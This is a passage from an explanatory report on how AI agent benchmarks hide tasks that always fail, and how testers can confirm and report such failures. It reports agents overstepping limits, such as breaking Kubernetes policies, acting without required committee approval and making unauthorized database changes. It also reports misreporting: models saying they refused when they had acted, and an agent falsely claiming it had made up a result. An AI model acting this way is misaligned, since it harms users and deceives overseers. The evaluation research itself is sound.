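Systems with the same score often failed different tasks. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each failed 104 tasks, but only 34 of those were the same for all three. Some of the difference is luck, since each system attempted each task only once for this comparison.

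Banerjee and colleagues then repeated the whole test twice, which makes it possible to estimate how many failures are permanent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system, averaged 85.5% over the three rounds. It failed 60 tasks in both the second and third rounds, and the published totals imply that it had also failed at least 30 of those in the first. So it failed between 30 and 60 tasks all three times, and these account for between 37% and 75% of its failures.

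Every system completed at least one task in each of the nine business areas. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average of 56.4%, and the weakest system still completed 40 of its 125 tasks.

*AutoOntologyBench* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a result much closer to zero. The study gave nine models 19,947 tasks based on technical sources such as chemistry databases, clinical guidelines and process records. Two DeepSeek models had almost the same average. The table shows their results on two chemistry sources, using totals calculated from the published rates.

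| Tasks | DeepSeek v4-pro | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All 19,947 | 35.5% | 34.5% |
| Two chemistry sources (5,000) | 1.1% | 28.3% |
| Everything else (14,947) | 47.0% | 36.6% |

Someone choosing between these models by average score would pick v4-pro. That is the right choice for most of the tasks but a very bad one for chemistry, which makes up a quarter of the test.

The chemistry failures are probably fixable. When Shao and colleagues gave the nine models rules derived from expert sources, the models' average score on the two sources rose from about 14% to about 62%. The models had mostly lacked the information that links one database's entries to another's.

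An agent can also succeed or fail at the same task depending on how the request is worded. On the Princeton dashboard, the agent most sensitive to wording kept only about 76% of its accuracy when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning.

The stated purpose of a task could matter in the same way. If an agent did worse on coding tasks when told they were for safety research, its average score on a test that mixed those tasks with others would hide the difference.

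### Reaching the goal by breaking a rule

Two of Shao and colleagues' sources let us count how often an agent breaks a rule while working toward its goal. Both involve Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines. A typical policy might require every section of the system to have a named owner, and the agent has to fix any section that lacks one.

The researchers recorded how often the agent reached the goal and how often it did so without making a forbidden change that took effect. Changes that the software blocked did not count as violations. When the models could look up reference passages but did not organize them further, they reached the goal in 54.2% of these tasks and did so without a violation in 50.2%. About one success in 14 therefore involved breaking a policy.

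The two rates differ by at most 0.4 percentage points over the whole benchmark. Violations were possible only in the 1,896 Kubernetes tasks, fewer than a tenth of the total, so the average almost hides them. With the expert-derived rules, the gap on the Kubernetes tasks shrank to 0.6 points, so many of the violations may have happened because the agents lacked information about the policy.

Other results suggest that agents usually respect explicit prohibitions. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 165 tasks prohibit something, such as using a particular tool or changing a protected record. The 16 systems obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of their trials on these tasks but succeeded in only 66.8%. They were much more likely to leave something out than to do something forbidden, and 644 of the 876 failures involved no prohibited behavior.

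Even systems with low overall success rates usually obeyed. The two lowest obeyed in 84.8% of trials, and Nemotron Super 3 120B, which ranked 14th, obeyed most often, in 95.2%.

This is good evidence against the idea that poor performance generally means dangerous behavior, but it may make the agents look safer than they are. Nemotron Super also used the fewest tools per task, and an agent that does less has fewer chances to break a rule. The test software shows agents only some of the available tools at each turn. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent may avoid a forbidden action because it refused, failed to act, or never had the necessary tool.

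### Tasks that no model completed

The largest set of shared failures comes from *LiveUIBench* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents had to build small personal apps and keep them working as a user added information, changed it and came back later. One app keeps a list of gifts to buy, for example, and another divides the costs of a camping trip. The apps use simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo.

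Of the 500 tasks, 339 defeated all 17 models. The researchers had sorted the tasks into three kinds.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Completed by at least one model | Completed by none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single app | 302 | 139 | 163 (54%) |
| One app coordinating three or four services | 130 | 12 | 118 (91%) |
| Several apps sharing records | 68 | 10 | 58 (85%) |
| All | 500 | 161 | 339 (68%) |

The second and third kinds both require the agent to keep information consistent across services or apps. The models as a group had some success with both, but ten of the 17 completed none of the 68 tasks of the third kind. The weakest models could easily have failed them all by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which completed 7.4% of all tasks, because a model with a 7.4% chance of completing each task would have only about a 0.5% chance of failing 68 in a row. DeepSeek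 V4 Pro also completed a larger share of the second kind of task than any other model, so its difficulty seems specific to apps that share records.

Partial credit makes these results look much better. The best model, Grok 4.6, passed 76.6% of the individual checks but completed only 98 tasks. Partial credit can also change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol passed more checks than Kimi K3 (71.1% to 61.1%) but completed fewer tasks (57 to 72).

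Each model attempted each task only once, so some of the 339 tasks may be possible for the models tested. Technical faults may also have contributed. GLM-5.3 completed no tasks, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, completed 48, which looks more like a broken setup than a loss of ability. The 17 models included none from Anthropic and none from OpenAI newer than GPT-5.6.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require tools such as databases, file stores and web services. The best model solved 51.2% of the tasks. Across all 24 models, 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model, and only 2% were solved by every model.

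These are pass^3 results, which require success in all three trials, so the 31% includes some tasks that models can do, but not consistently. None of the 15 categories averaged near zero. The hardest, which require choosing between servers and combining several steps, averaged about 14%.

Success fell as tasks required longer sequences of tools.

| Tools needed in sequence | Average success |
|---|---|
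| 1 or 2 | 39% |
| 3 or 4 | 23% |
| 5 or more | 13% |

This agrees with *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), an earlier review of 27 papers on agents' failures, which concluded that doing well on the parts of a task does not reliably lead to completing the whole. A task's length alone would normally lower the success rate without reducing it to zero. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would still complete a ten-step task about 35% of the time. A rate of exactly zero suggests that at least one step fails every time, or that there is a problem with the test.

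The scoring in *DynamicMCPBench* also makes some possible tasks look impossible. When people checked the automatic verdicts on one model that solved about half the tasks, they agreed with about 95% of the passes but only 74% of the verdicts overall, which implies that they disagreed with roughly half of the failure verdicts. The software replays recorded results, so an agent that finds a new way to reach the goal can fail. Some tasks were also faulty, and those were especially likely to go unsolved.

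### Are the unsolved tasks the dangerous ones?

Most of the unsolved tasks in these benchmarks do not look dangerous in themselves. Someone whose app can't coordinate three services has wasted some time and will probably do the job another way. A failure is more dangerous when the agent appears to have finished the task.

In one *LiveUIBench* trial, a user asked an app to give a task about a wetland sensor medium priority. The screen showed a confirmation and the priority "Normal", but the priority was saved as "low" and was still "low" after the user closed the app and came back. Zhang and colleagues checked both what the screen showed and what the agent had done in the underlying services. In 1,351 of the 4,254 steps where the screen passed its checks, the services failed theirs, and a user would have little reason to suspect a problem.

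The same pattern appears less often in the customer-service results. In 508 of 6,432 trials, about 8%, the agent's reply met the requirements even though the agent had not carried out every required action. Depending on the task, a customer might believe a refund was coming when nobody had issued one.

Agents can also do too much. In one trial, a customer asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to process a $15.50 purchase. The agent did so correctly and awarded 155 loyalty points. When the customer pressed for details that the software had not provided, the agent wrongly claimed that it had made up the earlier result, and it later processed the purchase again. The customer ended up with two transactions and 310 points. The reply still passed its check because it gave the correct number of points for one purchase.

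Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 91.8% of the payment tasks in the main test, so a company that looked only for categories the model always fails would not have found its problem with payments.

At least one public chatbot was consistently wrong in a potentially serious way. Rabanser and colleagues describe a chatbot that New York City launched to advise businesses. Ten journalists asked it the same question and received different answers, all wrong. The chatbot also repeatedly gave advice that was illegal to follow.

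The table ranks the main examples by likely harm. The ranking is a judgment, since the sources do not record how much each failure would have harmed a real user.

| Failure | How often it happened | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| City chatbot gives wrong advice | All ten answers to one question | High if a business acts on it |
| Agent breaks a Kubernetes policy while reaching its goal | About one success in 14 | Ranges from a missing label to a security problem |
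| Agent processes a purchase twice | One documented trial | Moderate, and usually reversible |
| Agent's reply passes although a required action is missing | About 8% of trials | Depends on the action |
| DeepSeek v4-pro fails chemistry questions | About 99% of trials | Low if someone checks the answers |
| No model can run an app that uses several services | 118 of 130 tasks | Mostly low, unless the app reports success |

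In these examples, the tasks that agents always fail are mostly not the ones where they do serious harm, but the evidence is too thin to make that a general rule. The Kubernetes results count violations without grading their severity, so a missing label counts the same as a security hole. The app tasks include payments and shared expenses, and some of the 339 unsolved ones could involve sending money to the wrong person. Zhang and colleagues have not released the complete evaluation materials, so outsiders can't yet check how many of those tasks ended with the app reporting success to its user.

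## How can testers find a category that always fails and confirm it?

A run of failures in a category limits how high the system's success rate there could be, but no number of failures proves that it always fails. Testers also have to check that the tasks are possible, because a broken test can produce a zero success rate even if the system is capable. Finding candidate categories is easier than confirming them, since any large set of failures contains groups with no successes, but many of those groups don't reflect a real weakness.

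### How low is the success rate after a run of failures?

Suppose a system succeeds in a share p of its trials in a category, and the trials are independent. The chance that it fails n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. When p is small, the *rule of three* approximates this limit as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p.

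| Trials, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

On the smoke detector task in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the runner-up failed 20 trials in a row, which put the upper limit on its success rate at 14%. Its success rate over all 30 trials turned out to be about 7%. After the 20 failures, a tester would have been right to say that the rate was probably below 14%, but wrong to call the task impossible.

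The 45% limit after five failures mostly reflects how little testing there has been, so it is not a sign of ability. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule of three can similarly make a side effect that nobody has observed look more common than it is.

The formula also applies only to the kinds of tasks the tester sampled. Thirty failed attempts at making pizza put an upper limit on the success rate for pizza, but they are weak evidence about cooking in general. To put a limit on the rate for a category, the tester has to sample different tasks from it. GPT-6 Astra's eight failures to sit down came from eight different tasks, so they are evidence about the category, but eight failures only lower the upper limit to 31%.

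The same formula works in reverse for a system that never fails. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses it to plan small medical trials. Up to 31% of patients given a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently. If doctors try a protective treatment on seven patients and none loses hearing, they can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. For 95% confidence, they would need nine patients.

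Confirming a low failure rate takes far more trials. A tester needs 299 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than 1% of the time, and 2,995 to show that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. If the tester decides in advance to allow one failure, the 1% target takes 473 trials.

Many safety checks run each task only once. To measure what such checks miss, *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) gave nine models 20 office-software tasks and repeated each one at least eight times, for 2,128 runs in total. It counted unauthorized changes to the database as damage. One task required an agent to wait for a committee's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would have missed the problem 84% of the time. A tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

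No model did damage on every run of any task. In the main development set, models did damage in 13 pairs of a model and a task, but a single run of such a pair showed no damage 80% of the time on average. Twenty tasks are too few to show that agents never do damage consistently, but a tester who looks only for tasks that always fail could easily miss the ones that cause harm.

### Some categories score zero by luck

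A system that succeeds 20% of the time in a category will fail five trials in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). If a benchmark has 50 such categories with five trials each, about 16 of them will show no successes and look like categories the system always fails, even though it can do all 50 kinds of task.

Running more trials fixes this, but it takes many of them. With ten trials per category, about five of the 50 categories would still score zero by luck. Bringing the chance of even one false alarm below 5% takes 31 trials per category, or 1,550 in total.

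The upper limits also need adjusting if the tester wants all 50 to hold at once. One simple method is to divide the 5% by the number of categories, which leaves 0.1% for each. This adjustment raises the upper limit after ten failures from 26% to 50%.

Most of those 1,550 trials are unnecessary, because a single success shows that a category doesn't always fail. The tester can run each category until its first success or its 31st failure. For categories that succeed 20% of the time, this takes an average of five trials each, or about 250 in total, with the same protection against false alarms. Only categories at or near zero need all 31 trials. But stopping at the first success exaggerates the success rate, so the tester needs a separate run of trials to estimate it.

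### Stopping early when trials are expensive

Saving trials matters most for real robots, since someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that robot evaluations often have only 10 to 60 trials. The paper develops a *sequential test*, which lets the tester check the results after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Checking an ordinary statistical test this often would produce too many false discoveries, because each extra check is another chance for a random result to look significant.

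Their test compares two versions of a robot's control software. It keeps a running measure of the evidence that the new version is better, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one with each version, it updates the measure:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + ξ × (new version's score − old version's score))

The number ξ sets how strongly each result counts, and the test adjusts it using only earlier results. If the new version is no better, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore stop whenever the evidence reaches 20.

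Suppose ξ stays at 0.5 and engineers think they have fixed a category in which the old version always fails. Each success by the new version multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and a pair in which both versions fail leaves it unchanged. After eight successes, the evidence is about 26 and testing can stop.

The method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, based on data from more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated robot trials. Snyder and colleagues also found that giving partial credit distinguished two versions faster than counting only complete successes, but partial credit can't show whether either version ever finishes the task.

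### Borrowing information from other categories

A *hierarchical model* offers another way to cope with few trials. It assumes that the categories' success rates come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the results, and uses it to adjust each category's estimate. In a common version, the adjusted rate is:

(a + successes) / (a + b + trials)

The numbers a and b act like extra successes and failures borrowed from the other categories. Suppose the other categories average 80% and are similar enough that a = 8 and b = 2. A category with one success in two trials then gets an estimate of 75% instead of 50%, which is sensible because two trials provide little evidence.

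The model gives a category with no successes in ten trials an estimated success rate of 40%. If the system can't do those tasks, this estimate makes a total failure look mediocre, much as partial credit does. Even after 30 failures with no successes, the estimate would be 20%.

The error comes from assuming that every category resembles the rest. A tester can instead allow for a separate group of categories that the system cannot do at all. If 5% of categories belong to that group and the others follow the distribution above, ten straight failures in a category make it 99.8% likely that the category belongs to the group. That figure is probably too high, because this model gives almost no probability to success rates of 5% or 10%. Testers who use either model should also look at the raw counts, because the two models give very different answers from the same ten failures.

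Pooling is safer when the categories are alike. Among the 13 damaging pairs in Khurdi's development set, the rates of damage varied no more than chance would produce, but with so few pairs, real differences could have gone undetected.

### Could anyone have passed?

A success rate of zero can also mean that the test is broken. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that when a leading model fails every one of many trials of a task, the task itself is usually at fault. This advice is based on experience and comes without a count, but an OpenAI audit is consistent with it. The audit covered the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (27.6%) that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions.

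The airline part of τ-bench is particularly bad, with errors in 24 of its 50 tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page describing the cleaned-up version, lists wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's policy, ambiguous requests, and past dates that make the requested action impossible. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe some of these errors in *SABER: Small Actions, Big Errors*. In one task, the answer key expects the agent to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer doesn't want to do either, so an agent that follows the policy will fail every time. The researchers estimate that such errors limited the best possible score to about 70%.

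They corrected the answer keys, added missing details to the instructions and ran three models on both versions.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Repaired airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. The clearer instructions may have caused some of this improvement by making the tasks easier, but a buyer who relied on the original scores would have ranked these models wrongly.

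In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the order of the 19 agents. Even so, a tester who used the original version to list the tasks that agents can't do could have included some of the defective tasks by mistake.

### Faulty graders and interrupted runs

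Some tasks are possible but have a grader that rejects correct work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space while the hidden test requires two. Graders can also reject an answer that is better than the one their designers expected. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave a simulated customer a better result, but according to Anthropic, the test counted this as a failure.

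The task with the two spaces comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks that OpenAI audited in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so the company estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

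The best model nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is partly because some faulty tests are too lenient and accept incomplete work, which can hide a category that always fails. The effect can be large. When *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, corrected a scoring fault in the original, a small model's airline score fell from 93.3% to 28.7%.

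A grader that reads only the agent's messages can make the same mistake. In Khurdi's study, one family of models made the unauthorized change but reported that it had refused. Only comparing the database before and after the run revealed the change.

Failures can also come from the software and machines around the model. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, giving agents more computing resources raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by as much as 6 percentage points. Wang and Huang found that changing the harness had a much larger effect for small models on a laptop. One model scored 0.82 with their harness and 0.27 with the best of the three others. With the smallest model, 31 of the 54 runs on those three harnesses scored zero, and 53 stopped within two minutes although they had at least ninety minutes. One harness also recorded eight lost connections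 as completed runs.

A few checks catch most of these problems. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task and confirming that it passes, which shows that both the task and the grader work. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test with emotional customers, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand and corrected 101 before release. A person using the same kind of tools as the models then completed selected tasks that the models had failed in every trial, so those failures were not caused by impossible tasks.

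Testers can also check how the failed trials ended. If most of them stopped early, ran out of time or hit a connection error, the tester should repeat them with more time or a different harness before attributing the failures to the model. An explanation for the failure is more useful than another ten failed trials. For example, a robot that can't reach above a certain height will fail every task that requires reaching higher, and a tester can confirm that limit by measuring the robot's reach.

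### Where to look for candidates

The simplest way to find dangerous categories is to ask people who know the work. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways in which a reactor can fail, and a hospital or a bank could draw up a shorter list for an AI agent. Experts can write this list before the test begins and put the most harmful failures at the top. But the list will contain only failures that someone thought of. For example, a tester who checked only the obvious patient groups would not have found the untreated collapsed lungs that the X-ray model missed.

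When testing agents, a good place to start is actions that change something, such as canceling a booking or issuing a refund. Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' attempts at τ-bench tasks with correct solutions. Each extra or missing change reduced the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the type of task, while an extra or missing lookup reduced them by at most 19%. This gap is partly due to how the test is graded. It checks the final state of the database, so a wrong change leads to failure almost by definition. But changes made up only 14% to 18% of the agents' steps, so testers who focus on them have much less to inspect.

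When a benchmark is too large to sort by hand, a language model can do it. *EvalTree* (2025) builds a tree of the abilities that a benchmark tests:

1. A language model writes a short description of the ability that each task requires.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar abilities have similar numbers.
3. A program splits the tasks into groups of similar abilities, then splits those groups again, and so on down to single tasks.
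4. A language model names each group, based on the smaller groups inside it.

The tester then calculates the system's success rate for every group. A weakness in one narrow skill shows up even if the broader skill above it looks fine. The groups don't depend on the results, which removes one source of bias, but with so many groups, some can fail completely by chance. If a system succeeds at half of its tasks at random, about six of every 200 groups of five tasks will have no successes.

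Testers can also look for patterns in the failures. Slice Finder (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) searches combinations of recorded features, such as age and occupation, for groups on which a model does significantly worse. It limits how many groups it flags by chance, but it can't find a group defined by a feature nobody recorded.

Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to find those unlabeled groups. It uses a model trained on pictures and captions to place each image near others that resemble it. It then looks for clusters of similar images on which the tested model makes similar errors, and describes each cluster with the phrase that fits it best. In a test with 1,235 known problem groups, Domino found 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The groups it finds are worth following up, but a tester can't conclude much if it finds none.

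Agents leave a record of every step, which gives testers more information. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) divides that record into single steps, such as one search or one message. A language model scores each step and explains the score. When a step fails, every larger part of the run that contains it is also flagged. A separate review checks the whole run for problems that no single step reveals, such as repeating the same search.

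They tested this on 148 runs in which people had marked 841 errors. The runs covered general research tasks and programming tasks.

| Measure | Research tasks | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged steps that people had also marked | 82% | 86% |
| Flagged steps with the same type of error as well | 62% | 64% |
| Flagged steps that people had also marked, when the same model read the whole record at once | 29% | 7% |

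The improvement over reading the whole record at once is large, but these figures show only how often a flagged step was a real error. They don't count the errors the method missed. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, so an independent test would be useful.

Testers can also use a simulator to search for failures. A program makes small changes to a scene, such as dimming the lights or moving a pedestrian, keeps the changes that make the system do worse, and repeats. This can find combinations that no expert would list. Because the program selects for failures, the share of its scenes in which the system fails doesn't measure how often the system would fail in use.

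Incident reports take the least work to collect, and they come from real use. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on actual failures, which teams can find in their bug tracker and customer complaints. One report can also lead to many others. For example, the video of a Waymo in Atlanta prompted the search in Austin.

### Categories drawn after the fact

A tester who defines a category after seeing the results can always find one with no successes by grouping tasks the system failed. With enough labels to choose from, that category will also have a plausible name.

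Suppose a system fails 20 of 100 tasks purely by chance. A tester has 1,000 labels, such as "mentions a discount" or "involves two cities", and each applies to three tasks. About seven of those labels will cover only failed tasks. If "mentions a discount" is one of them, the tester might wrongly report that the system can't handle discounts, when those three tasks failed by chance.

The best protection is to write down the category before the trials. Often the idea for a category comes from the failures themselves, and then the tester has to try it on fresh tasks. If the original failures were luck, the system will succeed at about 80% of new tasks in this example, so the chance of five failures in a row is about 0.03%. Five fresh failures are therefore enough to dismiss luck, but not to show that the success rate is near zero. Getting the upper limit on that rate below 5% takes 59 failures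 in a row.

If new tasks are hard to make, the tester can look for categories in one half of a benchmark and check them in the other half. The category's definition has to stay fixed during the check. If the tester excludes a task the system passed because it "wasn't really a case of that kind", they are again defining the category to fit the results.

Khurdi fixed the criteria for each finding before testing three new models. One finding that had looked promising did not meet its criteria, so the paper demoted it. The plan also required at least eight model-task pairs in which the model caused damage to confirm how often a single clean run misses damage. The new models produced five, so the paper reports that result as unconfirmed.

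The definition should also use a feature that someone can recognize before the attempt, such as "requests that need a refund" rather than "tasks on which the agent loses track of its plan." The category of failures in the faulty Waymo software only partly meets this requirement, because anyone can see a stopped school bus but not whether the software has decided that the car is blocking it.

A filter that picks out the tasks in a category will make some errors, and if the category is rare, those errors can hide the failure. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tasks belong to a category that always fails, and the system completes 90% of the rest. A filter catches 95 of the 100 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other tasks, or 495. The system would succeed at about 76% of the flagged tasks, so a tester who treated them all as the category would see a slightly weak area instead of a total failure. To avoid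 this, people have to label a sample of the flagged tasks by hand and calculate the success rate for only those that belong to the category.

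## How should results be reported so that total failures show?

A report on an AI system should list, next to the average, the categories in which the system never succeeded and those nobody tested. Some other summary numbers make a total failure easier to notice than the average does, but they can't replace the list because a tester can raise each of them by redrawing the categories.

### Four summaries of the same results

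The invented office agent completes 95% of its 900 routine tasks, 90% of its 80 harder tasks and none of its 20 irreversible actions. The table shows four ways to summarize these results and how each number changes when the tester groups the same results into different categories.

| Summary | Original categories | Routine tasks split in two | Irreversible merged with harder | Irreversible merged with routine |
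|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Equal-weight mean | 61.7% | 70.0% | 83.5% | 91.5% |
| Mean of the worst 5% of tasks | 54% | 54% | 72% | 90% |
| Worst category | 0% | 0% | 72% | 90% |

The average accurately measures how many of these tasks the agent completed, and regrouping the tasks into different categories can't change it. But a developer can still raise it by adding easy tasks.

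A system that completed about 62% of every kind of task would have the same equal-weight mean but need very different precautions. The mean is also sensitive to small categories. One success among the irreversible actions would raise it as much as 45 more successes among the routine tasks.

To calculate the mean of the worst 5%, the tester gives each task its category's success rate and averages the 50 lowest rates. Those belong to the 20 irreversible actions at 0% and 30 harder tasks at 90%, so the mean is 54%. This measure draws attention to the system's weakest results, but 54% looks like mediocre performance and doesn't reveal that the system always fails some tasks. The result also depends heavily on the cut-off, since the worst 2% of tasks average 0% and the worst 10% average 72%.

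This calculation needs a success rate for each task or category. If the tester instead used the pass or fail result of each trial, the worst 50 results would all be failures for any system that averaged 95% or less.

Only the worst-category score shows the zero, but not which category failed or whether the failure matters. A robot that can't polish shoes gets the same score as an agent that deletes the wrong records. If a system scores zero in two categories, fixing one of them leaves the score unchanged.

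The worst-category score also tends to fall as the tester adds categories, because each small category could score zero by bad luck.

Merging the irreversible actions with the routine tasks raises all three alternatives to at least 90%. A developer could easily justify the merger, since deleting an old record is a routine request in many offices. Setting the categories before the test and keeping them for later versions of the system makes such a merger harder. Publishing the outcome of every trial, as Toyota's researchers did for their robots, lets outsiders regroup the results.

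Another option is to report the total harm, which is 2,053 units in this example. Redrawing the categories doesn't change the total as long as each failure keeps its own severity. But the total depends heavily on the assumption that a failed irreversible action does 100 times as much harm as any other failure. If the ratio were 10, the total would be 253. A report that uses total harm should therefore publish its severity ratings.

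### A minimum report

Suppose a company plans to give the agent 2,000 tasks a month. Forty of them will be payroll changes, which the test did not include. A report for this company could begin with three lines:

- Average: 92.7% of 1,000 test tasks completed.
- No successes: irreversible actions (0 of 20).
- Not tested: payroll changes.

The details would follow in a table.

| Category | Successes and trials | 95% interval | Expected tasks per month | Harm per failure | Usual failure |
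|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 855 of 900 | 93% to 96% | 1,800 | 1 | Work left unfinished |
| Harder | 72 of 80 | 81% to 95% | 140 | 1 | Work left unfinished |
| Irreversible | 0 of 20 | 0% to 14% | 20 | 100 | Wrong record deleted or wrong payment sent |
| Payroll changes | Not tested | Unknown | 40 | Up to 100 | Unknown |

The interval for irreversible actions uses the previous section's upper limit on the success rate after a run of failures. Even at that limit, the agent would fail about 17 of the 20 irreversible actions it faces each month, so the small number of trials is no reason to ignore the result.

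The company has to supply the expected exposure, because the developer's test may have a different mix of tasks. In this example, irreversible actions make up 2% of the test but 1% of the company's work. Even at 1%, they would cause 2,000 of the 2,104 units of harm expected each month from the tested categories.

The last column can change the decision. If the agent had refused all 20 irreversible actions, its success rate on them would still be 0%, but the company could have a person do them with a short delay.

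### Why "not tested" needs its own entry

A reader who sees an empty cell for payroll may assume that the tester found no problem. Leaving payroll out of the average is also misleading. On the tested categories, the company can expect 1,836 successes in 1,960 tasks, or 93.7%. Anyone who applies that rate to all 2,000 tasks assumes that the agent handles payroll as well as it handles the other categories.

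Counting every payroll change as a failure would lower the average to 91.8%, and counting every one as a success would raise it to 93.8%. The gap in testing therefore leaves the average uncertain by only two percentage points, but payroll failures could add as many as 4,000 units of harm a month, nearly tripling the total.

A category can also go partly untested even if no one leaves it out. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes a joint test by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes. The institutes tested three models on 12 scenarios involving sensitive information, such as welcoming new employees or processing refunds. Each institute built its own test software and ran each model ten times per scenario.

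The institutes scored correct work separately from safe handling of data. An agent that never sends an email can't leak a password in it, so they marked that safety check "NA" and left it out of the safety rate. They also reported how many checks they marked this way. In the Korean institute's runs of its own six scenarios, one model passed 227 of 283 safety checks, or 80%, but another 67 were "NA". If those had applied, its rate could have been anywhere from 65% to 84%.

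Unfinished runs need the same treatment. When the Singaporean institute ran those six scenarios, the same model reached the step limit in 8 of 60 runs, which the institute excluded. The model got everything right in 34 of the remaining 52, or 65%. Counting the unfinished runs as failures would lower that to 57%. Readers can make this correction because the institute published the number of excluded runs.

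In one scenario, a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses the agent for the supplier's identity and prices, which it must not reveal. In the Singaporean institute's runs, two of the three models did the job correctly all ten times, but neither passed every safety check in any run. Across the institute's six scenarios, one of these two models passed every safety check in 31 of 60 runs, or 52%. That average combines 0 of 10 in the laptop scenario with 31 of 50 in the other five.

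### Keeping safety out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into a reliability score. They leave safety out of the score and treat it as a *hard constraint*, a requirement that an agent must meet however well it does on everything else.

If safety were a fourth part of the score with equal weight, an agent could make up for a fall in safety from 1.00 to 0.97 by improving each of the other three parts by 0.01. Someone reading only the total would not notice that the agent had started to do more harm.

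But their measure of harm is itself an average. A low-severity violation scores 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and only the worst violation in each task counts. The researchers average these numbers over the tasks with violations and subtract the result from 1, so a higher final score means less severe harm.

Suppose an agent commits one violation in 1,000 tasks, and it is high-severity. Its harm score is 0, the worst possible. If the agent also commits low-severity violations in nine other tasks, its behavior is worse, but its average severity falls to 0.325 and its harm score rises to 0.675.

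The combined safety score, which also accounts for how often violations happen, correctly falls, but only from 0.999 to about 0.997. Both scores look excellent for an agent that has done serious harm. This is partly because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one on this scale, while the office example uses a ratio of 100.

Counting violations at each level of severity avoids these problems, and Rabanser and colleagues publish charts of this kind. A reader can use the counts to check a constraint such as "no high-severity violations" directly. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same research, recommends setting minimum thresholds for safety and consistency before deploying an agent.

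Reports should give a confidence interval even for a count of zero. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 26 τ-bench tasks five times. Even if those 130 runs were independent, an agent with no serious violations in them could still have a true violation rate as high as 2.3%.

*CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that offer emotional companionship, subtracts points for faults. It weights the faults by tier, adds them up, divides the total by 6 and caps the result at 1. Once the deduction reaches the cap, further faults don't lower the final score, so a system with ten times as many faults as another could get the same score of zero. The rules reduce this problem by requiring testers to list the positive score, the deductions and the final score separately. They also require results for each scenario and each ability instead of a single total.

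### What standards ask for

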